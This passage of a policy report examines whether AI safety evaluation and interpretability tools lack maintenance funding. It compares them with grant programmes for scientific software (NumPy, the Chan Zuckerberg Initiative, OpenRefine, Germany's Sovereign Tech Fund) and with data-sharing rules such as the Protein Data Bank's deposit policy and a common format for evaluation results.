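The sceptic can claim both decisions as proof that the tooling now exists, since two expert organisations looked at a free tool and preferred it to their own. But before that, at least three organisations had built and maintained separate frameworks for similar purposes, and Apollo spent three months finding out whether it could give up its own. Apollo moved because a paid team was there to answer questions, which suggests that free code alone would not have been enough. That support is the hardest part of a shared tool to fund.

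Other parts of the work may still be where harnesses were in 2024. UK AISI wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure around a harness is rarely documented and "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". AISI gave no count, and it was introducing a guide, the Playbook, meant to fix the problem. But it works with many of these teams, so it is well placed to know. The Playbook has been available for less than six months, so it is too early to tell whether teams have stopped rebuilding this infrastructure.

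### What would show a shortage

The sceptic and the critics could settle much of this by measurement. Four kinds of evidence would help, and some of each already exists.

Duplicated work, such as the quality checks that users of Inspect Evals repeat for themselves, is the easiest to count. A survey could ask each organisation how many hours it spent on these checks in a year, and compare the total with the hours that one thorough check that everyone trusts would take. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may find an error that the first one missed, but an eighth team probably won't. Tools that look similar may not be duplicates. AISI's list of Inspect add-ons includes eight sandboxes, but they mostly run on different kinds of infrastructure. The list also includes two frameworks, one from AISI and one from Redwood Research, with exactly the same one-line description, and somebody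 would have to use both to find out whether the field needs two.

Unmet requests are harder to interpret, because asking takes no effort. In their 2025 feedback, users of Inspect Evals wanted to change a test's scoring or sandbox without editing its source code, and to run hundreds of copies of a test at once more easily. Fabian Degen, a master's student at Oxford who helped build TransformerLens 3.0, tried to collect such requests from the whole field in 2026. His survey asked AI safety researchers what code they kept having to rewrite, which features they lacked the time to add to their current tools, and which experiments they couldn't run for lack of software. The survey closed on 1 September, and Degen planned to publish a list of wanted projects, partly to show newcomers what was worth building, but he does not appear to have done so by early December.

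Degen expected many of the answers to be features for existing tools. If so, a long list would mean more work for the same few maintainers, who would have to review whatever newcomers wrote. A wish list also can't show how much anyone wants each item. It would be more useful to ask what each researcher would give up for a feature, such as a week of their time or part of a grant.

A third sign would be researchers who rely on tools that nobody maintains. Vivaria is a mild case, since METR warned its users and named a replacement. The tests in Inspect Evals need closer attention. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. In the November release, one test of scientific knowledge won't run on the two newest supported versions of Python, because it needs a package that the collection installs only on older ones. The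 fault is small, and the maintainers documented it.

New tests are a greater risk, because since 8 May 2026 their code has stayed with whoever wrote it. Inspect Evals said it could no longer maintain quality and compatibility in a single package, and that its long checks were discouraging contributors. Most of the remaining checks inform users about a test's quality but don't keep it off the list. The sceptic can call this a sensible redesign, and other large software collections have done the same. In May 2027 somebody could check by running every test that joined the register in its first month and counting how many still work. If nearly all do, contributors are maintaining their own code and the collection never needed more staff. If a third have broken and people are still using them, the collection needed maintainers it didn't have.

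The most serious evidence of a shortage would be two versions of the same test that give the same model different scores, because the shortage would then be affecting published results. Inspect Evals maintainers have warned that this can happen when an update to a package changes how a test behaves without anyone noticing. Some of the project's tests stopped working altogether when a Hugging Face package they rely on moved to version 4.0.0.

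To measure the problem, a researcher would run one model through both versions with identical settings and the same n questions. If the model gets a proportion p of them right, the random element in its answers will rarely produce a gap larger than

2 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 questions and a score of 60%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points between the old and new code, so a bigger gap almost certainly comes from the code. Contributors to Inspect Evals already make such comparisons, but theirs are less conclusive because of small samples and unknown settings. Running old and new code side by side on the 20 most cited safety tests would remove both problems. It would cost little more than the model's answers and an engineer's time to get the old code working.

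## Whether maintenance grants keep research software alive

If tools decay because nobody pays for their upkeep, maintenance grants should keep them working, and the tools should deteriorate when the grants stop. Alignment tools have had too few grants to test this, but scientific software has had hundreds, and at least one large programme has ended.

### NumPy's eleven years without a grant

NumPy is a free library for the programming language Python, used to calculate with large tables of numbers. Nearly every scientific Python library, including Astropy, relies on it. *Array Programming with NumPy* (Harris, Millman and colleagues, 2020) notes its part in the discovery of gravitational waves and the first image of a black hole. Its first developers were students, faculty and researchers who needed it for their own work, and many enjoyed building something important with like-minded people.

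NumPy received its first dedicated grant in 2017. In 2011 Fernando Pérez, the founder of a related project, told a conference that all of scientific Python depended on the free time of about 30 unfunded people. NumFOCUS recalled this speech when news of the grant surprised NumPy's users. The software developer Wes McKinney objected that NumPy had received other kinds of help. NASA money had supported its two predecessors, the company Enthought had paid developers to work on it, and academics such as its creator, Travis Oliphant, had written code when they could have been writing papers.

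Even so, NumPy became indispensable over 11 years without a direct grant, which counts against the simplest view, that research software needs grants to survive. But volunteers kept the library going without ever giving it a general overhaul, and the Sloan Foundation (2017) described a substantial "technical debt", meaning old shortcuts and design decisions that make later changes harder. The debt limited what developers could add and made it difficult for newcomers to join them.

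NumPy's first grants went to the University of California, Berkeley. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave $645,020 over two years, according to NumFOCUS's *NumPy receives first ever funding thanks to Moore Foundation*, and the Sloan Foundation gave $659,359. A Berkeley team under the NumPy developer Nathaniel Smith planned to clean up the whole codebase and rebuild the parts that define arrays and data types. The team also planned to hold meetings, train new contributors and set up a process for judging large changes.

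The grants were slow to produce work. They began as a single proposal, which the two foundations split in half, and their schedules then diverged. Nathaniel Smith (2017) told other developers in *Another grant update, & numpy job ad is up!* that the team didn't get a job advertisement through Berkeley's administration until late December.

Two years later Gommers (2019), in *A new grant for NumPy and OpenBLAS!*, estimated that the $1.3 million had sped up development by about 25–30% and made some larger changes possible, such as a redesign of how NumPy generates random numbers. Gommers is one of NumPy's leading developers, so this is an insider's rough figure, but it is a modest one, since it implies that nearly four-fifths of the work would have happened without the grants.

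### The Chan Zuckerberg programme

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, tried the same approach on a much larger scale. Its Essential Open Source Software for Science programme gave grants of $100,000 to $400,000 over two years to maintain and grow tools used in biomedicine.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) awarded $5 million in its first cycle to 32 proposals covering more than 40 tools (CZI, 2019). It added 23 grants worth $3.8 million in May 2020 (CZI, 2020) and 17 more worth $3 million that November (CZI, *CZI Awards $4.7 Million for Open Source Software and Organizations*, 2020). In the fourth cycle, it made 35 grants worth $11.1 million and set aside another $4.9 million to recruit and retain contributors from underrepresented groups (CZI, 2021).

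By June 2024 the programme had awarded $53 million to 195 proposals in six cycles (Strasser and Hertweck, 2024, *Five years of supporting open source software*). Another foundation, Wellcome, paid for some of the sixth cycle, according to the programme's own list (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, *Essential Open Source Software for Science*). The average grant was about $272,000, or $136,000 a year, slightly less than the $150,000 that critics of Astropy's funding had allowed for one developer.

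NumPy applied in the first cycle together with OpenBLAS, a library that does much of NumPy's heavy arithmetic but that few NumPy users have heard of. They received $195,000, about 80% of their request. Martin Kroeker had made more than ten times as many changes to OpenBLAS in two years as anyone else, so the library depended almost entirely on him. The grant reserved $55,000 for OpenBLAS, mostly to pay for more of his time.

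Gommers spent NumPy's $140,000 on its governance, website, documentation for beginners and mentoring for new team members. The sum was about a tenth of the Berkeley grants, and Gommers reasoned that a tenth more technical work would not change much, but a larger team might. The programme was unusual in allowing this. Gommers wrote that most funders wanted "shiny new features" and often ruled out maintenance and community building. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Improving Usability and Sustainability for NumPy and OpenBLAS* records that both libraries received a second grant in the third cycle, partly to continue the same work.

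### How well did it work?

Strasser and Hertweck, who worked on the initiative's evaluation, surveyed the people it had funded. Of those who replied, 95% said the programme had been extremely or very important to their project's success, and 85% said the same about its support for the project's main maintainers. But the respondents were answering a funder that might pay them again. Strasser and Hertweck told grantees that the initiative's ability to fund them was only as strong "as the stories you share". There is also no comparison with similar projects that applied and got nothing.

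Some of the claimed benefits are weaker still. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *How open source software is transforming biomedicine* points out that six of the funded tools helped build AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. One of them, NumPy, had been standard in scientific Python for years before the first grant, so AlphaFold's developers would almost certainly have used it anyway.

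The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* found that maintainers of mature projects generally felt able to solve their own technical problems, but wanted help with managing the project, finding contributors and planning for the long term. NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, hired a community manager and told the evaluators that the difference for its maintainers was "really striking". PsychoPy, which runs psychology experiments, used its grant to keep going until its own revenue could support it, but few other grantees had anything to sell.

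The sixth cycle appears to have been the last. Bioconductor (2024), a family of software packages for genomics, announced in July 2024 that five of its projects had won grants in that cycle. In the same month the initiative published its evaluation, in which it described an "urgent need to continue and expand" support for such software. It is unclear why the programme stopped.

### OpenRefine runs short

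The tools that the Chan Zuckerberg programme supported included OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, such as a list that spells the same town in four ways. By late 2025, all of OpenRefine's remaining grants were about to end. According to its *Funding Opportunities 2025*, the project needs about $140,000 a year to pay a very small team built mainly around one person who supports its developers.

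In 2025, OpenRefine approached or considered at least 14 funding sources, with help from a fundraising consultant. The Wikimedia Foundation had no more to give. The Mellon Foundation did not reply. The FLOSS Fund, which supports free software, committed $25,000, enough for about nine weeks. With that and a planned deficit of $36,184, OpenRefine could keep the team until 30 April 2026.

OpenRefine's fundraisers concluded that the period of large grants for software communities ran from 2019 to 2024 and was over. They reported that funders now preferred AI and "breakthroughs" to maintenance, that many restricted applicants by region or technology, and that a single grant rarely covered a year's costs. The dates they gave match those of the Chan Zuckerberg programme exactly, which lends their account some support, although OpenRefine had just lost several grant competitions and so had reason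 to blame the funders.

The shortage threatened the paid team more than the program itself. The code is free, and volunteers can keep repairing it, as NumPy's did. But they would lose the person whose job was to help them, and NumPy's history suggests that overdue work would gradually build up.

One of OpenRefine's ideas for replacing grants was a support programme that would sell institutions services, such as webinars and a newsletter, instead of asking them for donations. This could at least partly overcome free riding, since a university with no budget for donating to software projects may well have one for buying services, and the project can refuse services to those who don't pay.

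### A new fund and a British one

The Open Source for Science Fund, a successor of sorts to the Chan Zuckerberg programme, opened in May 2026 at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs funds for donors. The fund's director, Dario Taraborelli, helped start the earlier programme. On 30 November the fund announced its first 18 grants, worth $10.1 million over two years, all for software used in the life sciences.

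The Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) reports 423 letters of intent from teams in 33 countries. The 18 grants equal about 4% of those letters. The fund gives the success rate as about 10% of "the full application pool", which presumably means the full proposals it invited after reading the letters and would put their number at roughly 180.

Competition on this scale takes time away from maintenance, because the people who write proposals are often people who would otherwise be fixing bugs. Suppose a letter takes two working days and a full proposal takes ten, though both figures are invented. The applicants would then have spent about 2,650 days on the first call, or 12 years of one person's work. At $150,000 a year, that comes to $1.8 million, nearly a fifth of what the fund gave away.

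The new fund judges proposals partly on how much they matter to "data-intensive and AI-driven research", and its descriptions of the winners focus on new abilities, such as letting scientists direct their usual tools in plain language, or making basic libraries run faster and connect to AI systems. Some of this is overdue modernisation described in fashionable terms. Still, a project like OpenRefine, which mainly needs someone to keep doing the same job, would have had trouble writing a winning proposal.

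Of the 19 tools highlighted in the fund's announcement, at least 12 had already received Chan Zuckerberg money, including Galaxy, Fiji and scikit-learn. Funders may be returning to tools they know to be good, but the repeat awards also show that two years of support seldom made a project financially self-sufficient. The new money also came too late to prevent a gap in funding. A two-year grant that began in July 2024 would have ended four months before the fund named its winners.

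Government money may follow. In October, a data office at the US National Institutes of Health became a supporter of the fund (Open Source for Science Fund, 2026). So far, they plan to study what maintainers need, and neither side has named a sum.

Britain's Research Software Maintenance Fund has a narrower purpose. The Software Sustainability Institute runs it with public money, and in August 2026 it announced 19 projects that will share about £2.73 million. Its *Announcing the 19 projects funded through the Research Software Maintenance Fund* reports that 12 of them support software first released in 2014 or earlier. One group will move several mapping libraries off pandana, which nobody maintains any more. Another will replace the outdated graphics system in an X-ray simulation program. Volunteers put off repairs like these, although a few of the projects also add features.

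| Programme | Size of each grant | Length | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential Open Source Software for Science, 2019–2024 | $100,000–$400,000 | Two years | 195, worth $53 million |
| Open Source for Science Fund, first call, 2026 | Up to $250,000 for specialist tools, $1 million for widely used libraries | Two years | 18, worth $10.1 million |
| Research Software Maintenance Fund, second round, 2026 | Up to £150,000 | At most 12 months | 19, worth about £2.73 million |

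The British limit of 12 months works for a well-defined repair by people already employed, but it works poorly when a team has to hire, as NumPy's slow start at Berkeley suggests. If recruiting an engineer takes four months, eight months are left for the work, and the engineer will be looking for another job during the last few.

### Building and running

Individual programmes may not reflect how funders behave in general. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a nonprofit, has tried to add up the grants behind the archives, publishing systems and software that researchers share. In its *2026 State of Open Infrastructure report* (2026), the total since 2001 is $663 million, of which $192 million went directly to the infrastructure. Of that, $105 million paid for research and development and $64 million for operations, the work of keeping a system available from year to year. Operations received about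 a tenth of the $663 million.

Most of the rest, $411 million, went to what the analysts call adjacent work, meaning research that uses an infrastructure without paying for it. Another $23 million helped people adopt one, and the analysts could not classify $37 million. They offer two interpretations of the gap between direct and adjacent money, which could both be true. A small investment may be supporting a great deal of research, or the research may depend on systems whose funding has not grown with it.

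These totals depend heavily on how the analysts sorted the grants. They collected records from funders' websites, public databases and tax returns, then searched the titles, descriptions and recipients for the names of infrastructures in their catalogue. In the 2025 edition of Invest in Open Infrastructure's *The state of open infrastructure grant funding*, a grant counted as adjacent even if a researcher had only promised to deposit a dataset in an archive. By 2026 the adjacent figure came from an automatic classifier, which scored about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

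The split between development and operations is especially uncertain. In the 2025 edition, direct funding was also about $192 million, but only 20% of it went to operations, compared with 33% in the next year's edition. With the total unchanged, a few new grants could not have caused this increase, so the analysts must have reclassified many old ones. Development received more than operations in both editions, but grant titles are a poor guide to how organisations spent the money because, as the analysts note, they often raise money for new features to keep existing services running.

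Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Where the money goes* (2026) states that its analysis covers only grants that appear in public sources. It therefore leaves out membership fees, sales, support from a host university and volunteers' time. Many infrastructures cover their running costs from these sources, so a small share of grants going to operations does not prove that operations are short of money. The catalogue also leans towards archives and publishing systems, and covers less about code libraries like NumPy or TransformerLens.

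One of its stronger findings is that 22 of the 34 infrastructures with more than one direct grant got all their grants from a single country, although researchers in other countries often used them. NDIF also has only one national funder, and its award ends in 2028.

### Testing a grant against what would have happened

None of this shows what effect a grant has, because funders choose promising projects, which might have flourished anyway. Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues also warn in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) that funding may alter contributors' motives and the balance between paid and voluntary work, a worry that Astropy's developers shared.

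*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) is one of the few attempts to isolate the effect of maintenance funding. It examines Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on software that many other programs depend on. The fund's contracts start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. The study covers four of the earliest projects the fund supported: the Python Package Index, the file-transfer program curl, tools for the programming language Fortran, and RubyGems, which distributes code for the language Ruby. Together they had 12 repositories, or separately managed collections of code.

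The method, called generalised synthetic control, estimates how these repositories would have developed without the money. Domenech Burin first found 62 unfunded repositories that resembled them in popularity and in how much other software depended on them. A statistical model then extracted the patterns that the unfunded repositories had in common over time, such as a general rise in activity. It worked out how closely each funded repository had followed those patterns before its contract, and projected them forward. The effect of the money is the gap between what happened and the projection:

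effect = log(actual activity) − log(projected activity)

The gap for commits (saved changes to the code) averaged 0.89 over the quarters after the contracts began. Since e to the power 0.89 is about 2.44, the funded repositories had 144% more commits than the model predicted without funding. The table below applies the same conversion to every outcome. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the funding had no effect.

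| Outcome | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| New bug reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed bug reports and requests | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

Domenech Burin concludes that the money made existing developers busier but did not attract new ones, and found no evidence that it helped to clear the backlog. The finding about contributors seems fair. The backlog finding is easy to misread as evidence that the money had no effect. The estimate for closed reports is large and positive, nearly as large as the estimate for commits, but too imprecise to rule out chance. Releases fell by an amount close to statistical significance, which could be because developers were busy with deep repairs or could be chance.

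The study covers only 12 repositories from four projects, so one eventful year at RubyGems could affect three of them. Domenech Burin, who works for the agency that runs the fund, treats the percentages as showing the direction of change rather than its precise size. Gommers had estimated a far smaller gain for NumPy from a larger sum. Some of the difference may come from what the two studies count, because developers contracted to write code will produce more commits whether or not users benefit. The averages also combine the periods during and after each contract, so they cannot show whether activity fell back after the funding ended.

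Grants seem to be a dependable way to get particular work done, such as an overhaul, new documentation or more hours from somebody like Kroeker. They are much less dependable for finding the next maintainer. When grants end, a few projects have their own income, as PsychoPy did, and the better-known ones often win another grant. Others spend their reserves while they look for more funding, as OpenRefine did.

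### Terms that alignment funders could copy

The most useful term in the Chan Zuckerberg programme, which cost nothing, let applicants request whatever their project needed, including maintenance, documentation and mentoring. An alignment funder could state in its call that applicants may propose a year of reviewing code and answering users. TransformerLens and Inspect Evals maintainers would then not have to invent a new feature to justify funding for upkeep.

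The joint application is a second term to copy. OpenBLAS was nearly invisible to users and would have struggled to win a grant on its own, but NumPy's developers knew how much they relied on it. Interpretability tools also depend on other libraries. If the team behind Interpreto could include NNsight's maintainers in its application, some of the money would reach the library whose failure would hurt Interpreto most.

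The size of the Chan Zuckerberg grants would suit some alignment tools better than others. The average of $136,000 a year is more than twice the annual rate Bryce Meyer asked donors for in 2025 to support TransformerLens, but less than a third of the cost of the three-person team sought for Inspect Evals. A uniform cap would not suit both projects, so the new fund sensibly has two tracks, one for specialist tools and one for software that many others depend on.

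A two-year grant is long enough to hire somebody, but the timing of the renewal decision matters as much. None of these programmes seems to have guaranteed a decision well before a grant ran out. A funder could promise one at 18 months, which would give a maintainer half a year to find other money or hand the tool over properly. This would take alignment funders little work, since they support so few tools.

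Domenech Burin's results make clear that funders should not judge a maintenance grant by the number of commits. Inspect Evals has better measures in its targets for replying to contributors. A funder could ask for the typical wait for a first reply and the age of the oldest unreviewed contribution, both before the grant and a year after it ends.

The best comparison would be with projects that nearly won a grant. Domenech Burin wanted to use applicants that the German fund had shortlisted and then turned down for lack of money, but they had not agreed to let researchers use their data. Asking for this consent on the application form would solve the problem. Alignment alone has too few shared tools to give a clear answer, so its funders would do better to use the same form as the Open Source for Science Fund, which has just turned away about 400 applicants.

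## Whether deposit rules can produce shared reference data

A reference dataset is data kept to a common standard so that different groups can build on it and compare results. A grant can pay someone to maintain one, but only once the data have arrived. Often the data already exist, but the researchers who produced them have little reason to submit them. Under a deposit rule, a journal or funder requires researchers to place their data in a public archive as a condition of publication or payment. Structural biology has had such rules since about 1989, long enough to assess their effects.

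### From seven structures to a rule

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. They record each shape as a list of every atom's coordinates, which is too long to print in a paper. In the 1960s, anyone who wanted another laboratory's coordinates had to wait for punched cards or magnetic tape to come by post.

At a symposium in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to keep a shared archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) recounts that he immediately flew to England to arrange help from Olga Kennard, who ran an archive of small-molecule structures. Hamilton's archive, the Protein Data Bank, opened that October with seven structures.

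Contributing to the archive was voluntary. Tom Koetzle, who took over after Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to crystallographers to tell them about it, and by the end of 1980 it held about 70 structures. Everyone gained from seeing other people's coordinates, but each group had a good reason to withhold its own. A structure could take years of work, and a group that kept its coordinates private could publish more papers from them before its rivals had a chance.

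In the 1980s some crystallographers began to campaign for a deposit rule. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. A committee of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) spent several years discussing what a deposit should contain.

IUCr's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989) asked authors to deposit both the coordinates, which are a model of the molecule, and the structure factors, the X-ray measurements they had fitted the model to. Authors could ask the archive to keep the coordinates private for up to a year after publication and the structure factors for up to four years. Their paper had to state that the data were in the archive.

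### How the rule gained force

The union couldn't compel other publishers to adopt the policy, so it urged them to. Before 1989 few journals required deposition. Ten years later almost all required at least the coordinates, according to *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (Baker and Saenger, 1999). *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the early 1990s the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences became the first funder to require the same of its grant-holders.

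Not every journal enforced its rule. Wlodawer, in *Making protein structure coordinates available*, reported papers published without coordinates in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. Letters to the last two journals got replies, and the authors deposited their data. The editors of *Cell* and *Nature* did not answer. Wlodawer suggested that journals refuse new papers from anyone who still owed coordinates for an old one.

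The 1989 policy was weak because an author could write the sentence it asked for without depositing anything. Baker and Saenger recommended that journals withhold final acceptance until the author supplied the archive's code for the entry, which an editor can look up in a minute. They also recommended that journals check that the data were in the archive.

Critics also attacked the permitted delays. *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues, 1998) discussed a proposal to end them at the journal *Science*. A third of respondents to a journal's poll wanted to keep the delay for coordinates. Baker and Saenger worried that companies would stop publishing or move to journals without a rule, so they proposed shorter delays instead of none. But in January 1999 the Protein Data Bank reported that requests for delay had fallen in a year from well over 75% of new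 entries to about 20%. The archive had also changed its release procedure, so the campaign may not explain the whole drop.

Structure factors took much longer to become compulsory. IUCr's *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* (2000) adopted most of Baker and Saenger's recommendations, but the archive did not require structure factors until 2008, 19 years after IUCr first asked for them. Many journals had enforced only the policy's rules on coordinates. That may be why Berman, Vallat and Lawson describe structure factors as optional under the 1989 guidelines, although those guidelines ask for them.

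### How much of the growth came from the rule?

The archive grew faster after 1989. Its running totals for 1980, 1989 and 2000 are approximate. The last column gives the constant yearly rate that would take the archive from the previous row's total to the current one.

| Year | Structures in the archive | Yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 7 | – |
| 1980 | About 70 | 29% |
| 1989 | About 370 | 20% |
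| 2000 | About 13,600 | 39% |
| 2014 | 100,000 | 15% |
| 2026 | More than 250,000 | 8% |

Growth roughly doubled in the decade after the guidelines, but crystallographers were also producing more structures, helped by better ways to make and crystallise proteins, brighter X-rays and faster computers. Other methods added to the total, starting with nuclear magnetic resonance in the 1980s. Large structural genomics programmes began determining structures in bulk around 2000. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* credits these programmes with greatly accelerating deposits, and notes that the archive received 9,250 structures in 2011, more than in its first 25 years.

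The table therefore can't show how much of the growth the rule caused. The change in hold requests is better evidence that crystallographers' habits changed, because it doesn't depend on how fast laboratories worked. The response to Wlodawer's letters is also better evidence, because those authors had their coordinates ready and sent them only when an editor asked.

### What happens to an entry

A deposit rule creates work for the archive. Researchers upload their data through a single website, which passes each entry to one of several centres around the world according to location and workload. Software checks the distances and angles between atoms, looks for overlapping atoms, and compares the protein's sequence with sequence databases. Curators then review the entry and deal with anything unusual. Burkhardt, Schneider and Ory (2006) wrote in *A Biocurator Perspective* that even structural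 biologists didn't understand the curators' job well, a complaint that software maintainers would recognise.

The most important check compares the model with the measurements. From the coordinates, a program calculates what the X-ray measurements should have been, and then computes

R = Σ|F(observed) − F(calculated)| / ΣF(observed)

where each F is the strength of one spot in the X-ray pattern. A perfect match would give 0, and a good protein model usually gives about 0.2. A researcher can push R down by adjusting the model to fit noise, so crystallographers set aside a small share of the spots, build the model without them, and calculate R again on those alone. This second figure, called R-free, exposes a model that fits only the data used to build it.

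Nobody can do this without structure factors. In 2008, twelve published structures in the archive were alleged to rest on fabricated data, and half of them had no structure factors. The archive convened experts, who ran candidate checks on every entry. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues report that the chosen methods could pick out the suspect structures.

Depositors now get a report that ranks their structure against the whole archive and against others of similar resolution. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues write in *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (2013) that one crystallography journal began requiring these reports with manuscripts in 2010, and that the archive asked other leading journals to do the same. Many now require them. The curators check the data, but journal reviewers still have to judge whether the data support the paper's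 conclusions.

### The cost of the archive and the value of its contents

The US centre had a joint federal grant of $34.5 million over five years from 2019, or $6.9 million a year. About half came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose share for 2020 was $3,420,423, according to its *PDB Management by the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics* (2020). The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy paid the rest. *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* reports that the three agencies renewed their support in early 2024 for another five years.

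That excludes the centres in Europe and Asia. In 2014 the European centre had at least six funders, including the Wellcome Trust and the European Union, and a Japanese government agency funded the one in Osaka. Each centre has to renew its funding every three to five years, but the centres are unlikely to all lose it at the same time. NDIF has a single funder and no partner abroad that could take over if that funder stopped paying.

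wwPDB (2016), the partnership of these centres, put the yearly cost of archiving at about 1–2% of the cost of producing the data. It assumed that a structure costs $100,000 on average. On that assumption the 9,250 structures of 2011 cost $925 million to produce, and archiving cost somewhere between $9 million and $19 million a year worldwide.

Estimates of the archive's total value rest on the same $100,000 per structure. wwPDB valued the contents at $12 billion in 2016, and *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* gives more than $23 billion for over 230,000 structures in 2025. These figures estimate the cost of recreating every entry, which nobody would want to do, since some proteins have many entries. Wlodawer once counted 19 sets of coordinates for lysozyme alone among entries still awaiting release. But even if only a tenth of the entries were worth recreating,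 replacing them would cost more than running the archive for a century.

AlphaFold gives a better idea of the archive's value. The program predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Google DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 public structures, scoring its predictions against the deposited coordinates. In 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in a blind prediction contest. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which two of AlphaFold's creators shared, "depended critically" on open access to the archive. Both work for the archive, but their claim is hard to dispute. Without the archive, DeepMind would have had to collect coordinates from thousands of laboratories, many of which had closed or lost their files.

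Researchers in the 1960s hoped that collected structures would help them predict new ones. This took half a century, far longer than any grant would have lasted.

### Genome centres release their data overnight

Crystallographers who wanted to end delays pointed to a stricter field. IUCr's *Open letter* argued that gene sequencing had never allowed extended holds.

GenBank, the main US archive of DNA sequences, opened in 1982 with government money. At first its staff copied sequences out of journals, and by the mid-1980s they were more than a year behind. In the late 1980s journals began to require authors to submit sequences themselves and print the entry's number in the paper, much as crystallography journals did.

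The Human Genome Project went further. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that large sequencing centres should automatically release assembled stretches of more than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably within 24 hours, and submit finished sequence to a public database immediately. Under these Bermuda Principles, centres released their data long before they had a paper to publish.

Funders had unusual power to enforce this because a few large centres did most of the work and depended on a small number of funders, chiefly NIH and the Wellcome Trust, to renew their grants. Breaches were easy to spot, because anyone could see whether a centre's sequence had appeared. The centres also had less to lose from sharing than a crystallographer did. Their job was to produce sequence for others to use, and seeing what other centres had finished helped them avoid duplicating work.

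Funders could impose release rules only on the work they funded. Celera Genomics began sequencing a rival human genome in 1998 with investors' money, so it could use the public sequence without having to release its own overnight. *Science* wanted Celera's paper, which it published in 2001, so it made an exception and let the company keep the data on its own website, with restrictions on use, instead of placing them in GenBank.

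### Charging for language data

The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) charges users for shared data. It collects and distributes recordings and texts that people have transcribed or labelled by hand, which researchers need for work on speech recognition and translation. The US Defense Department's research agency gave the University of Pennsylvania money to start the consortium in 1992. The LDC was then expected to support itself through membership and licence fees, with further grants for particular projects.

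In recent years a basic annual LDC membership has cost a university about $2,400 and a company about ten times as much. The fees gave LDC an income that didn't depend on a single funder's priorities. LDC has lasted 34 years and published hundreds of datasets. Licences also let it distribute material it couldn't have given away, such as newspaper text and broadcasts whose owners would allow only research use. Because LDC can refuse data to people who don't pay, it largely avoids free riding.

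LDC's fees limited access, because a few thousand dollars is little to a large laboratory but a lot to a student working alone or a department in a poor country. LDC has offered some students free data, but they have to apply. For years the standard test of English grammar-parsing programs was an LDC dataset, and people without a licence often made do with a free sample of less than a tenth of it. The fees also kept readers who couldn't pay from checking published results. In 2015 speech researchers released LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of free recordings from public-domain audiobooks, and it quickly became a standard test as well.

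LDC's model would suit an alignment dataset that is expensive to make and that companies want, such as thousands of expert judgements of model behaviour. It would be a poor fit for evaluation results, because outsiders need to see them to check them.

### A common format for evaluation results

Evaluation results are the obvious candidate for an alignment archive. They are now scattered across papers, leaderboards and company reports, often without the details needed to compare them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta. Two sources using different evaluation harnesses reported its score on the knowledge test MMLU as 63.7 and 48.8.

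Sometimes the name of the measurement is the problem. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower score is better. The formula is

perplexity = e^(L/N)

where L is the model's total error on the text and N is the text's length. One program counts length in tokens (the word fragments that models read) and another in words. For the same model, Llama-2-7B, with the same L, the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79. A reader who compared two papers might think that one of them had damaged the model.

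The EvalEval Coalition designed the Every Eval Ever format to prevent such mistakes. Each test run gets a file that records who ran it, which model they tested, how they accessed it, which harness they used, and what the score means. A second, optional file holds every question, reply and score. Converters produce both files from the logs of Inspect and two other harnesses, so Inspect users don't have to fill in a form.

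A program checks each submission for missing fields and wrong data types, and a maintainer reviews it before it joins the public collection. Nobody can alter the record after that. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record that points back to the old one. A retracted record stays visible with the reason noted. If two groups get different scores by valid methods, the collection keeps both. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests.

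The file of individual replies serves the same purpose as structure factors in crystallography. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, and compared the replies with the official ones. With only the overall scores, they could have seen that the results differed but not why. In one reasoning test, the official replies from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly higher. In another, the two runs used different questions generated by the same procedure.

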